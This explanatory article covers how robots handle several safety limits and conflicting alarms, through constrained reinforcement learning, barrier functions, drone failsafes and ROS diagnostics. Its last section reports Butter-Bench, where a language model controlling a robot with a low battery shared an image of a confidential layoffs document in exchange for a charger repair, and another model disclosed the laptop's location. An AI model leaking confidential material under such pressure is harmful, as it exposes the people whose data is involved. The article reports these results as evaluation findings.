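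Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, applied this approach to a real robot with six telescopic legs that had to stand up from random poses. They removed the reward and described the task only through limits. The robot had to finish in the right pose with its body level, never fall over or hit the floor with its body, and never swing a hip joint faster than 2 radians per second. In simulation, the trained policy reached the target pose, while policies trained on five hand-designed rewards did not. The policy then worked on the real robot without further training. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the constraints, because the five rewards covered only the robot's pose and falling over, and Ishihara and colleagues don't rule out that a better reward exists.

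One weakness of multipliers is that they can swing back and forth. For the inspection robot, continuing and taking the detour score the same when the multiplier for losing the robot is about 45.5. Just below that value, the robot continues and exceeds the limit by 0.016, so the multiplier rises. Once the multiplier passes 45.5, the robot switches to the detour, which is 0.05 under the limit, so the multiplier falls. The robot ends up with whichever plan it was using when training stopped. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) mention a 2020 method that reduces these swings by borrowing from the controllers engineers use to keep machines steady.

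### What is lost when costs are added first

A designer can undo the benefit of separate limits by adding the costs together and limiting only the total. If the walking robot's budgets of 0.02 falls and 0.10 overheating events become a single budget of 0.12, a policy with 0.11 falls and 0.01 overheating events is allowed. That policy falls five and a half times as often as the original budget allowed, but it stays within the combined budget because its motors rarely overheat.

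Weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the designer divides each cost by its budget before adding, so that a policy using both budgets in full scores 2. With a limit of 2, a policy that never overheats could still have 0.04 falls, twice the budget. With ten costs and a limit of 10, a policy that incurs no other cost could have ten times the budgeted falls. Lowering the limit to 1 would protect every budget, but it would also forbid a policy that uses every budget in full, which the designer meant to allow.

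Many benchmarks for safe learning combine costs in this way. In the simulated environments of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding dangerous areas, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. According to Ray and colleagues, who built it, the software outputs a separate cost for each kind of hazard and a total, which can be either the sum of the costs or a 1 whenever any cost is above zero.

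For their own experiments, however, they "fold all safety requirements into a single constraint" and use the second kind of total. Knocking over a vase therefore counts the same as hitting a gremlin, and doing both in one step counts once. On a scale where an unconstrained agent scores 1, a standard algorithm with a multiplier reduced the cost above the limit to 0.026, but its reward also fell to 0.24. An adjustable weight can therefore come close to enforcing one limit, though with a large loss of reward. The experiments didn't test whether the agent would have met a separate limit for each hazard.

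Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, also merges several costs into one. The costs in *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, show why a plain total can be hard to interpret. Its speed cost is 1 whenever the agent goes too fast, while its height cost grows with the distance above a threshold. If the two were added, changing the unit of height would change how many speeding violations equal one high jump.

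*OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which one to five simulated robot hands play the piano while limiting harms such as excessive motor power, extreme joint angles and collisions between hands. When a task has several costs, the benchmark compares their weighted sum with a single limit. A policy could therefore cause more collisions and stay within the limit by using less power. But each task in the published tests has only one kind of safety cost, so the results don't show how much this matters in practice.

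### A test with separate budgets

Other recent methods keep the budgets separate. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes an extension with one multiplier and one predictor of future harm for each limit. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) extends its method to several limits, such as collisions and battery level, by allowing only actions that are safe for all of them.

Ni, You and colleagues (2026) tested separate budgets more fully in *CORMA*. They trained simulated robots from recorded data on tasks such as driving in a circle or pushing a box. All ten task settings had one limit on leaving the track or colliding and another on driving too fast, and eight also had a limit on driving too slowly. They divided each cost by its budget and used the maximum ratio as a safety test, which a policy passed if the ratio was at most 1. On this test, the walking robot with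 0.11 falls would score 5.5, no matter how cool its motors were.

CORMA's policy chooses actions that fit a target reward and the remaining budgets. If the target is too high, the policy breaks its limits to reach it. CORMA therefore trains a separate small network for each limit to estimate how much reward the robot can still earn within that limit. Another network weights these estimates and combines them into the target. CORMA also merges several numbers into one, but the policy still receives each remaining budget separately.

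Ni and colleagues also trained altered versions to find out which parts mattered. They compared every version with existing methods, including BCQ-Lag, which uses multipliers. The rewards below are averaged over the ten settings and scaled using the recorded data.

| Method | Settings within all limits | Average reward | Highest cost-to-budget ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 10 of 10 | 85 | 0.98 |
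| CORMA with a Transformer network | 6 of 10 | 84 | 1.28 |
| CORMA with one estimator for all limits | 0 of 10 | 77 | 1.87 |
| CORMA without estimators | 4 of 10 | 70 | 1.48 |
| BCQ-Lag | 1 of 10 | 81 | 2.88 |

Using one shared estimator was less safe than using none, probably because it set targets that the robot could not reach safely. Separate estimators alone were not enough, however. The second version in the table kept them but replaced CORMA's main network, a Mamba model, with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. That version broke at least one limit in four settings.

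The results strongly support estimating each limit's effect separately, at least in these simulations. They aren't a direct comparison of separate budgets with a summed one, because every version had to meet the same separate budgets. The ratios are also averages over many runs, so some individual runs probably went over the limit even when the ratio was 0.98.

CORMA's policy takes the budgets as inputs, so an owner can change them without retraining it. In one simulated drone task, the policy stayed within all three budgets, even for combinations it had not been trained on. A policy trained with ordinary multipliers fits only the budgets it was trained for.

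### Averages and limits at every step

A constrained Markov decision process limits the expected cost, which is an average over many runs. Suppose the limit allows a robot's motor to overheat for an average of 6 minutes per shift. A policy that keeps the motor from overheating for nine shifts but lets it overheat for an hour on the tenth meets this limit exactly, but that hour may destroy the motor.

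Moghimi and Ávila Pires address this by limiting the average *excess*, which counts only the amount above the budget in each run. The policy with a steady 6 minutes per shift has an excess of 0, while the one with a single bad shift has an excess of 54 minutes on that shift, or 5.4 on average. In a test with a simulated car, a policy trained with a limit on the ordinary average often exceeded its budget, sometimes reaching more than twice the allowed amount. The same method with a limit on the excess went over budget much less and lost relatively little reward.

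Another option is to set a limit for each step. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) covers both per-step limits and limits on a whole run. If a 100-step run is limited to 0.1 expected collisions in total, the agent could take all of that risk in one step. A limit of 0.001 per step allows the same total but prevents this. However, the per-step limit applies to an average over runs, so individual runs can still end in a collision.

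Their algorithms also keep every policy within the limits during training, with high probability. They need to start with a policy that is already within every limit, and to know how far within each limit it is. For a self-driving car, this policy could be a cautious program with fixed rules. Stopping would not work as the starting policy for the inspection robot, because it has a 0.60 chance of losing the robot, three times the limit. When no safe policy is known in advance, the algorithms can look for one first, but they will violate some limits during the search.

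### Limits that can't all be met

If a locked door blocks the detour, none of the inspection robot's other three plans meets both limits, and neither does any random mixture of them. The mathematical problem then has no solution, but the robot still has to do something.

Multipliers work badly when the robot can't meet every limit at once. Because at least one limit is always exceeded, the weights keep growing until the task reward hardly matters. Which limit the robot breaks then depends partly on units. Continuing exceeds the limit on losing the robot by 0.016, while the busy hall exceeds the limit on injuries by only 0.0008. If both multipliers use the same η, the first rises 20 times as fast as the second, even though the hall carries five times the permitted risk of injury. Dividing each cost by its budget, as Ni and colleagues do when they judge safety, would correct the units. But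 the designer would still have to set a strict order of priority for which limit the robot should break first.

A failed training run doesn't prove that the limits are impossible to meet. Xu and colleagues trained two algorithms to play with four hands under power limits ranging from 4.32 to 144. After 5 million steps, both still exceeded the strictest limit. A better algorithm or more training might meet it, or no policy may be able to. The owner of a real robot would need to know whether any policy can meet the limit, because if none can, more training won't help.

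### Penalties, constraints and priorities

Shakerinava and colleagues compare the three approaches on a path-planning problem in which the shortest path to a target crosses a dangerous area. A fixed penalty for danger produces a path through part of the area, while a strict priority for safety produces a longer path around it. A constraint can produce either path, depending on the limit. If the limit is zero, it produces the same path as the strict priority.

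| | Fixed penalty | Constraint | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer sets | An exchange rate | A limit | An order |
| Value of reducing a risk that is within its limit | The same as above the limit | None | More than any gain in reward |
| Best policy may have to choose at random | No | Yes | No |
| Best policy may depend on the starting state | No | Yes | No |

Choosing between plans at random can help the inspection robot. With the original limits, its best single plan is the detour, which covers 2 machines. If it continues on a random 75% of shifts and takes the detour on the rest, it inspects 4.25 machines on average, and its average chance of being lost is 0.1995, just within the limit of 0.20. But on three shifts out of four, it takes a risk the owner would have rejected for a single shift. An owner who wants the limit to hold on every shift has to forbid such mixtures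 and accept fewer inspections.

The starting state matters because the budget covers the whole run. Suppose a robot may overheat for 10 minutes per run, and it reaches a junction where the fast route adds 8 minutes of overheating and the slow route adds none. It can take the fast route if it started at the junction, but must take the slow one if it started at the far end of the plant and has already overheated for 5 minutes. Its position and current temperature may be identical in both cases, so a policy based only on those can't be right every time.

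Giving the policy the remaining budget as an input solves this example, and both CORMA and the method of Moghimi and Ávila Pires include such information. The dependence on the starting state is therefore mostly a practical matter of what the agent observes. The need for random choices is harder to remove. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute both properties to constraints violating the independence axiom as well as continuity, whereas strict priorities violate only continuity.

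### Keeping a safety margin above zero

Control engineers have a method for limits that must hold at every moment of every run. It starts with a *margin*, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For the person alarm, the margin could be the distance to the nearest person minus 1.5 meters. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, explain how a controller can keep such a margin from falling below zero. In the simplest case, it allows only commands that satisfy

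rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it gets smaller, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the robot can always find a command that satisfies this condition, the margin is a *control barrier function*.

With α at 1 per second, the inspection robot may approach a motionless person at 2 meters per second from 3.5 meters away. At 1.7 meters, it may approach at only 0.2 meters per second, and at 1.5 meters it must stop. A *safety filter* applies this rule to any other controller, including a learned policy, by changing the controller's command as little as needed to satisfy the condition.

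The guarantee depends on what the robot can physically do. If the person is 1.7 meters away and walking toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second, the robot has to back away at 1.4 meters per second. If it can't, the margin isn't a control barrier function and the guarantee fails. The guarantee also depends on how the designer defines the margin. Battery charge minus 15% won't work, because the charge falls whenever the robot is away from the charger. A better margin also subtracts the charge needed to reach the charger. That amount shrinks as the robot drives there, so the robot can stop the margin from falling by leaving in time.

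Margins can conflict even when the robot could protect each one alone. For example, a person approaching from behind may require it to drive forward while a person in front requires it to back away, so the filter has no command that satisfies both margins.

Molnar and Ames combine the margins into one. The lowest margin is an obvious choice, because it is positive only when all the others are. But when a different margin becomes the lowest, the command can jump suddenly, which motors may be unable to follow. They therefore use a smooth version of the minimum:

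h = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + … + e^(−κh_N))

The result is never higher than the lowest margin and at most (ln N)/κ below it, where N is the number of margins and κ sets how closely the formula follows the lowest one. With four margins and κ at 10, the largest possible error is (ln 4)/10, or about 0.14.

If we define each margin of the inspection robot as 1 minus the alarm, state A has margins of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The formula gives 0.0999, almost exactly the lowest margin. The error is largest when all the margins are equal. With all four alarms at 0.9, the formula gives −0.04, so the filter treats the robot as unsafe although no alarm has reached its limit. The error always makes the robot more cautious. A κ of 100 would reduce the largest error to 0.014, but the command would then change almost as abruptly as with the exact minimum.

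States A and C again get the same score, but the robot can now respond to them differently. The filter uses the rate at which the merged margin changes, which is a weighted average of the rates of the four separate margins. The lowest margin gets 99.9% of the weight in both states. The filter therefore rejects commands that would drain the battery too far in state A, and commands that would bring the robot too close to the person in state C. It can do this because, unlike an operator who sees only the score, it has the four margins and a model of how each command affects them.

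Scaling also matters less here than in a weighted sum. Molnar and Ames suggest rescaling margins that have different units, and *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) compresses each margin before applying the same kind of smooth minimum. Rescaling keeps zero at zero, so it can make the robot more or less cautious but can't move any of the original limits.

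Merging doesn't resolve a real conflict, however. If people approach from both sides, the single margin falls whatever the robot does. A designer still has to check whether a safe command exists in every situation the robot may face, and decide what the robot should do when there isn't one.

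## How do working robots choose between alarms?

Drone autopilots have to choose between conflicting alarms in flight, where even waiting drains the battery. Two widely used autopilots do this without an urgency score. Each alarm is tied to an action, and fixed rules determine which action the drone takes. Other robots use layers of control, ranked tasks or reflexes. With any of these methods, the designer also has to keep the robot from switching between actions too often.

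### Two faults on one flight

PX4 is an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles. Its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes its *failsafes*, which are automatic responses to faults, and ranks their actions by severity. From mildest to most severe, the drone can warn the operator, hold its position, return home, land on the spot, stop its motors, or terminate the flight, which may release a parachute. If several failsafes trigger at once, the drone takes the most severe action requested.

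Suppose an operator sets the drone to hold its position if it loses its data link to the ground. For the battery, the operator chooses the recommended setting, which makes the drone return home at one charge level and land at a lower one. On one flight, both faults occur:

| Event | Link failsafe requests | Battery failsafe requests | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery falls to the warning level | Nothing | Warning | Continues and warns the operator |
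| The drone loses its data link | Hold | Warning | Hovers |
| The battery falls to the return level | Hold | Return | Flies home |
| The battery falls to the emergency level on the way | Hold | Land | Lands where it is |

This rule takes the maximum over actions instead of alarm levels, so the operator only has to decide what each fault requires on its own, not whether a battery at 20% is as serious as a lost link.

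The ranking orders actions by how drastic they are, which may not match how much they help. Suppose the operator has set the drone to land if it loses its link, and it loses the link over a lake just as the battery reaches the level that triggers a return. Landing outranks returning, so the drone lands in the water even though it has enough charge to fly home.

The ranking also suits drones better than other machines. It puts returning above holding, which makes sense for a drone because hovering drains the battery. If the inspection robot used the same order and had a low battery and a person in its path, it would drive to the charger rather than stop.

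With the recommended battery setting, PX4 also estimates how long the trip home would take, including the climb, the landing and a safety margin, and sends the drone home when its remaining flight time falls to that estimate. Both times are in minutes, so PX4 can compare them without a weight. At 5 meters per second, a drone 1.5 kilometers away needs five minutes for the level flight alone, while one 150 meters away needs 30 seconds.

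However, this failsafe works only if the autopilot can estimate the remaining flight time. For many batteries, that estimate requires the battery's capacity, which is unset by default. Without an estimate, the distance-aware return never triggers and PX4 doesn't warn that it is inactive, so only the fixed charge levels protect the drone. A silent alarm can therefore mean either that all is well or that the software has no data.

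Designers can't easily foresee every combination of faults. Ten faults that are each present or absent can occur in 1,024 combinations, even ignoring their order. PX4's *Failsafe State Machine Simulation* runs the same code in a web browser as on the drone, so a designer can switch on several faults and see which action the drone would take. The designer still has to judge whether that action is the right one.

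### When one failsafe interrupts another

A drone can crash if each new alarm overrides the response to the last one. *GCS Failsafe preventing emergency copter landing*, a discussion on the forum of another open-source autopilot, ArduPilot, describes a copter nearly a kilometer from home. Its battery is so low that the pilot has about 60 seconds to land it. Just before touching down, the copter loses contact with the ground station, and the link failsafe makes it climb again to fly home. The pilot orders another landing and the same thing happens, until the battery runs out and the copter crashes.

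The discussion contains no flight logs, so the case may be hypothetical. But another user had noticed the same problem about two years earlier and built a custom version of the software that ignores all failsafes during a landing. Someone replying in the discussion raised the general question of whether a second failsafe should cancel the first one's action, change it, or let it continue.

ArduPilot now has a setting, listed in *Battery Failsafe* as "Continue if landing on any failsafe", that keeps a copter landing when another failsafe triggers. In PX4, a landing started by the battery failsafe would outrank a return requested by the link failsafe, so the copter would also continue to land.

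Rules like these work only if the software can identify the source of each request. Some radio receivers can switch the drone to its return mode when they lose the pilot's signal. ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe* strongly advises against this setup because the autopilot can't detect the fault. The mode change can then override the response to a low battery and lead to a crash.

### An overall level with the details underneath

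The robot software ROS has a component that merges alarms but doesn't choose an action. According to *The diagnostic_aggregator package*, this component collects status messages from a robot's parts, sorts them into groups and usually gives each group the highest error level among its members.

The documentation's example robot has eight monitored parts: a motor in each arm and leg, and cameras on the left, right, front and rear. The designer groups them by type, such as motors or sensors, and also by side. When the left camera fails, both the sensor group and the left-side group show an error. The left camera is the only part in both groups, so an operator could identify it from the group levels alone. The operator can also open either group to look at each part.

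Anyone who reads only the overall level can't tell which part of the robot has failed. In *Polling overall diagnostics state*, a question posted in 2017, a user named Cerin wanted a light on a robot to turn red if anything was wrong. The overall status message contained "level: 2" and several blank fields, and Cerin asked whether the blanks meant that everything was fine. Level 2 means an error, but someone who didn't know the code couldn't tell that from the message, and nobody could tell from it which part had failed.

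A system that takes the highest level also has to handle parts that have stopped reporting. ROS marks these as "stale", a status separate from OK and error. A 2024 update to ROS stopped the aggregator from reporting an error for a group just because all its items were stale. This prevents false alarms from parts that are switched off on purpose, but a broken sensor may also stop reporting, so a designer still has to decide when a missing report is dangerous.

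By default, the aggregator publishes its summary once a second, which is fast enough for the battery alarm but too slow for the person alarm in state C. The "critical" setting makes the aggregator publish immediately when the status gets worse. ROS recommends this setting when a *watchdog*, a program that monitors the robot and can react to faults, reads the overall level. For the person alarm, a direct connection from the scanner to the brakes would still be safer, because it doesn't depend on the aggregator working.

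### Layers and ranked tasks

In 1986, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed controlling a robot without a central program that compares its needs. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, he built the controller from layers that run at the same time. The lowest layer keeps the robot from bumping into things, the next makes it wander, and the one above makes it head for distant places and explore them. The lower layers keep working even if a higher one fails.

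A higher layer takes control by replacing a lower layer's inputs or blocking its outputs. The designer decides in advance which signals each layer may replace or block, so the robot never computes an urgency score. A higher layer isn't necessarily more important for safety. A charging layer, for example, has to override part of the obstacle avoidance, or the robot could never touch its charger. The designer has to think through each such exception, and the number of pairs of layers that could conflict grows from 6 with four layers to 45 with ten.

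Layers often choose one behavior at a time, but a robot with several joints can sometimes do several things at once. Suppose the inspection robot carries a camera on a boom, which extends from a sliding carriage. If the carriage moves at x meters per second and the boom extends at y, the camera moves at x + y. The robot has three tasks:

1. Move the carriage at 0.5 meters per second to get out of a person's way.
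2. Move the camera at 0.3 meters per second to follow its target.
3. Keep the boom still to protect a worn joint.

The robot can set only two speeds, so it can't complete all three tasks exactly. A controller with strict priorities fixes x at 0.5 to complete the first task. The second task then requires the boom to retract at 0.2, which leaves no freedom for the third. A weighted controller instead minimizes the weighted sum of the squared errors.

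| Controller | Error in carriage speed | Error in camera speed | Error in boom speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priorities | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Equal weights | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Weight of 100 on the first task | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

With equal weights, the carriage moves out of the person's way more slowly to protect the joint. A weight of 100 almost removes this delay, just as a large weight can approximate a strict order when a robot chooses between plans. The strict controller protects the first task completely, but it can require extreme speeds. If the only remaining motion affects the second task 1% as strongly as usual, the controller must make that motion 100 times as fast. It can also produce a sudden jump when the order of the tasks changes. Designers can combine the methods by giving safety strict priority and weighting the remaining tasks.

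### Reflexes that bypass the central program

A robot may have no time to compare alarms after a severe contact. If its arm moves at 0.5 meters per second and its controller needs a tenth of a second to react, the arm travels another 5 centimeters before the controller responds. Some designers therefore connect the sensors to the motors through a short route, modeled on the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove.

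In 2017, Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin presented an artificial nervous system that sorts a robot arm's contacts into light, moderate and severe "pain". The arm pulls back from light and moderate contacts, and faster from moderate ones. After a severe contact, it becomes passive instead of pulling back even faster, because further movement could make the damage worse.

*A neuromorphic robotic electronic skin with active pain and injury perception* (2025), by a team at City University of Hong Kong, describes a robot skin that separates urgent signals from ordinary touch. Ordinary touch signals go to the robot's central processor. When the pressure passes a set threshold, the skin sends a signal directly to the motors, and the arm pulls away without waiting for the processor. The skin also sends a regular pulse while it is intact, so if a cut interrupts the pulse, the robot can tell that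 the skin is damaged.

"Pain" here means a threshold set by a designer, unlike the learned signal in *The Pain Axis*. The reflex gives that threshold absolute priority, so nothing else can affect the response. An arm that pulls away from one person may hit another behind it or drop a heavy load. Reflexes therefore suit cases where the same movement is nearly always right. Braking when someone is too close to the inspection robot is a good candidate for a reflex, but driving to the charger isn't.

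### Switching too often

A robot that always responds to its highest alarm can fail even when it has enough time to deal with every problem. Suppose the inspection robot has a charger and a data station two minutes apart. Its battery alarm is at 0.61 and its storage alarm is at 0.60. Each alarm rises by 0.01 per minute unless the robot is addressing it. Charging lowers the battery alarm by 0.10 per minute, and uploading data lowers the storage alarm at the same rate.

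The robot reaches the charger with its battery alarm at 0.63 and its storage alarm at 0.62. After less than six seconds of charging, the storage alarm is higher, so the robot leaves for the data station. It uploads data for a few seconds until the battery alarm is higher, then drives back. Researchers call this pattern *dithering*. The robot spends nearly all its time driving, and after about 40 minutes both alarms reach their limits, even though both stations work properly.

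One remedy is *hysteresis*, which means using different thresholds for starting and stopping. A thermostat works this way when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If the inspection robot keeps charging until its battery alarm falls to 0.1, it stays at the charger for 5.3 minutes. It then reaches the data station with a storage alarm of 0.69, uploads for 5.9 minutes, and leaves with both alarms below 0.2.

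The robot can also use a switching margin, changing task only when another alarm exceeds the current one by a set amount. In this example, any margin above about 0.025 gives it enough time at each station to make progress. If the stations were ten minutes apart, the longer trips would require a margin above about 0.12, so a margin that works in one plant may fail in a larger one.

Autopilots similarly continue a response once they have started it. By default, the ArduPilot battery failsafe waits until the voltage has been below its threshold for 10 seconds, so a brief dip doesn't send the drone home. Once triggered, the failsafe can't be reset until the autopilot restarts. In PX4, most failsafes first make the drone hold its position for a set delay. If a fault in satellite positioning clears during that delay, the drone resumes its mission. Once it has started to return or land, it continues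 even if the fault clears. The distance-aware return also continues even if the battery estimate improves on the way.

A robot committed to one task responds less to everything else. The inspection robot should finish charging before it uploads its data, but it should interrupt any task to stop for a person. Its designer therefore has to list the alarms that can interrupt a commitment.

### A robot that had to eat and drink

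Lewis and Cañamero tested how much commitment is best in *Hedonic quality or reward?* (2016). They gave a Nao humanoid robot two simulated needs, food and drink. Each had a deficit that rose by 0.4 points per second, and the robot "died" if either reached 100. Red and green balls around a small arena served as food and drink, and each bite or sip lowered the matching deficit by 10.

The robot pursued the need with the higher motivation, which it computed as

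motivation = deficit × (1 + α × cue)

The cue is the size of the largest matching ball that the camera detects, or zero if there is none. The parameter α sets how much the cue counts. While the robot is eating, a food ball is close to its camera, so a higher α keeps it eating for longer. If α × cue is 0.5, no drink is in sight and the drink deficit is 60, the robot eats until its food deficit falls below 40. If α × cue were 0.1, it would stop at about 55. The formula therefore works like a switching margin that grows with the deficits.

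Lewis and Cañamero compared three fixed values of α with a version in which a simulated hormone controlled α. Eating or drinking released the hormone, which raised α. It then fell back to the low value, with the excess halving about every 3.3 seconds. They tested the robot in an easy arena, where it could readily see both resources, and a difficult one, where food and drink were in separate areas and a box blocked the view. The robot made 10 runs of up to six minutes in each condition.

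| α | Mean discomfort, easy arena | Mean discomfort, difficult arena | Deaths, difficult arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1) | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 of 10 |
| Medium (0.35) | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 of 10 |
| High (0.6) | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Controlled by the hormone | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 of 10 |

No robot died in the easy arena. In the difficult one, the robot with low α nearly always died, because it left resources too soon. The difference between its 9 deaths and the 2 at medium α is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 2 deaths at medium α and 4 at high α could easily be. The results are therefore stronger evidence that too little commitment is dangerous than that too much is.

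The high α setting had the lowest average discomfort in the difficult arena but twice as many deaths as the medium setting. Lewis and Cañamero explain that a robot with high α often reduces the smaller of its two deficits, which lets the larger one approach the limit. Reducing the smaller deficit lowers the average discomfort, and the average largely hides how close the larger deficit is to the limit.

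They had already chosen their discomfort score with this problem in mind. With a plain average, a dead robot with deficits of 100 and 0 would score 50, while a living one with two deficits of 60 would score 60 and look worse off. They therefore used

discomfort = 100 − √((100 − d₁)(100 − d₂))

where d₁ and d₂ are the deficits. This gives 100 for the dead robot and 60 for the living one. The same idea works as a merging rule for the inspection robot. Multiplying 1 minus each of the four alarms, taking the fourth root and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.48 for state A and 0.30 for state B. Any alarm at its limit sends the score to 1. But even this score missed the pattern of deaths once the researchers averaged it over whole runs, because a run can have many comfortable minutes and still end in failure.

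The hormone was meant to separate two behaviors that a fixed α ties together. Persistence is continuing with one need after a different need has become larger. Opportunism is going after something less urgent because it happens to be in view. With the hormone, the robot was about as persistent as with medium α but only about as opportunistic as with low α. This seems useful for a robot that has to cross a room without getting distracted. The robot still died in half the difficult runs, though the researchers had not tuned the hormone's settings for performance.

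In a third experiment, food was plentiful and drink was scarce. With the ordinary hormone, the robot died in 4 of 10 runs. When drinking released extra hormone, regardless of how much the drink helped, the robot died in 1 of 10. When eating released the extra hormone instead, it died in 3 of 10. A bonus for the scarce resource may help a robot stay at it long enough, but these samples are too small to be sure.

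### Charging in a hot place

In *Cognitively-inspired homeostatic architecture can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018), Stovold, O'Keefe and Timmis tested a harder conflict, in which meeting one need makes the other worse. A small wheeled robot could recharge only under a lamp that also heated it. They simulated the charge and temperature readings in software, so a failed run did no damage.

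The CogSis controller makes decisions with a simulated flock of agents. Two points attract the flock, one for charge and one for temperature, and the strength of each depends on the matching sensor. When enough of the flock gathers around one point, the robot seeks the lamp or flees from it. Each agent also heads for a goal that it projects ahead of itself and updates only periodically, so the flock doesn't react instantly to every change. The robot uses a memory learned in advance to determine which color of light to look for.

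At each time step, the robot gained 0.3 units of charge under the lamp and lost 0.1 elsewhere. Its temperature rose by 1.3 under the lamp and fell by 0.8 elsewhere. It therefore had to spend between 25% and 38% of its time under the lamp to keep running indefinitely.

Stovold and colleagues compared CogSis with a version that used one fixed threshold for each need. Each system made 13 runs of up to 29 minutes. CogSis failed in 1 run and the threshold version failed in 6. Their survival times differed significantly (p = 0.03).

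This shows that CogSis beat a simple threshold, but it may not show that a robot needs a simulated flock. The threshold version signaled a need to recharge when the charge was below 2.5 units and stopped as soon as it rose above that level. A robot that leaves the lamp at that point has less than a minute of charge left. A second, higher threshold for leaving might have removed much of CogSis's advantage, but the researchers did not test one.

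An earlier experiment with separate lamps for charging and warming is harder to interpret. One version reached the 29-minute limit in 4 of 6 runs and the other in none. According to the text, CogSis did better, while in the results table the better result appears under the threshold version. The table's column headings are probably swapped, but the second experiment is more reliable evidence.

### Language models in charge of a robot

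A language model that controls a robot can receive every alarm as text, so it doesn't need a merged score. But it has no fixed rule for choosing between alarms unless the designer adds one. *Butter-Bench* (2025), by Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, tested language models that controlled a small wheeled robot in an office. It included ordinary delivery tasks and a test of whether a low battery could push a model into doing something wrong.

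Researchers let the robot's battery run low and made the model believe that its charger was broken. They then offered to fix the charger if the model shared an image of a laptop screen. The screen showed a document, clearly marked confidential, about upcoming layoffs.

Claude Opus 4.1 sent the image. It described the screen as an email inbox, and Sharrock and colleagues acknowledge that it may not have understood that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to read out or share the text on the screen. But when the user offered to come and close the laptop, GPT-5 gave its exact location, which could help someone who wanted to read the document.

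These results don't show that the low battery caused either response. The paper reports no matched test with a full battery and a working charger, and it doesn't give the number of trials. Claude might have sent the same image if asked politely. A better test would first check that the model could read the confidential label, then make the same request with the battery full and low, and with and without the offer of a repair.

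A real fault prompted the test. During development, the robot's battery was running out and its dock wasn't working, but the software kept telling Claude Sonnet 3.5 to dock. After many failed attempts, the model produced pages of jokes and dramatic error messages, including a musical about docking. The researchers could not reproduce this with newer models, although Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failure. An ordinary rule, such as parking the robot and calling a person after three failed attempts, would have helped more than a calmer model.

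Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose tested more directly whether language models can balance needs in *BioBlue* (2025), using simple text simulations without a robot. In some of them, the models had to keep several values close to their targets over many steps. They often did this well at first and appeared to understand the goal. Later in a run, they sometimes began to push one value higher and higher while neglecting the others. A short test would miss this failure, which matters because a robot may have to balance its needs for months.

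Developers have since replaced the models in both studies with much more capable ones, so the results may not apply to current systems. Either way, a designer can have the language model plan deliveries and talk to people while ordinary code controls the battery and the brakes, using fixed thresholds that no conversation can change.
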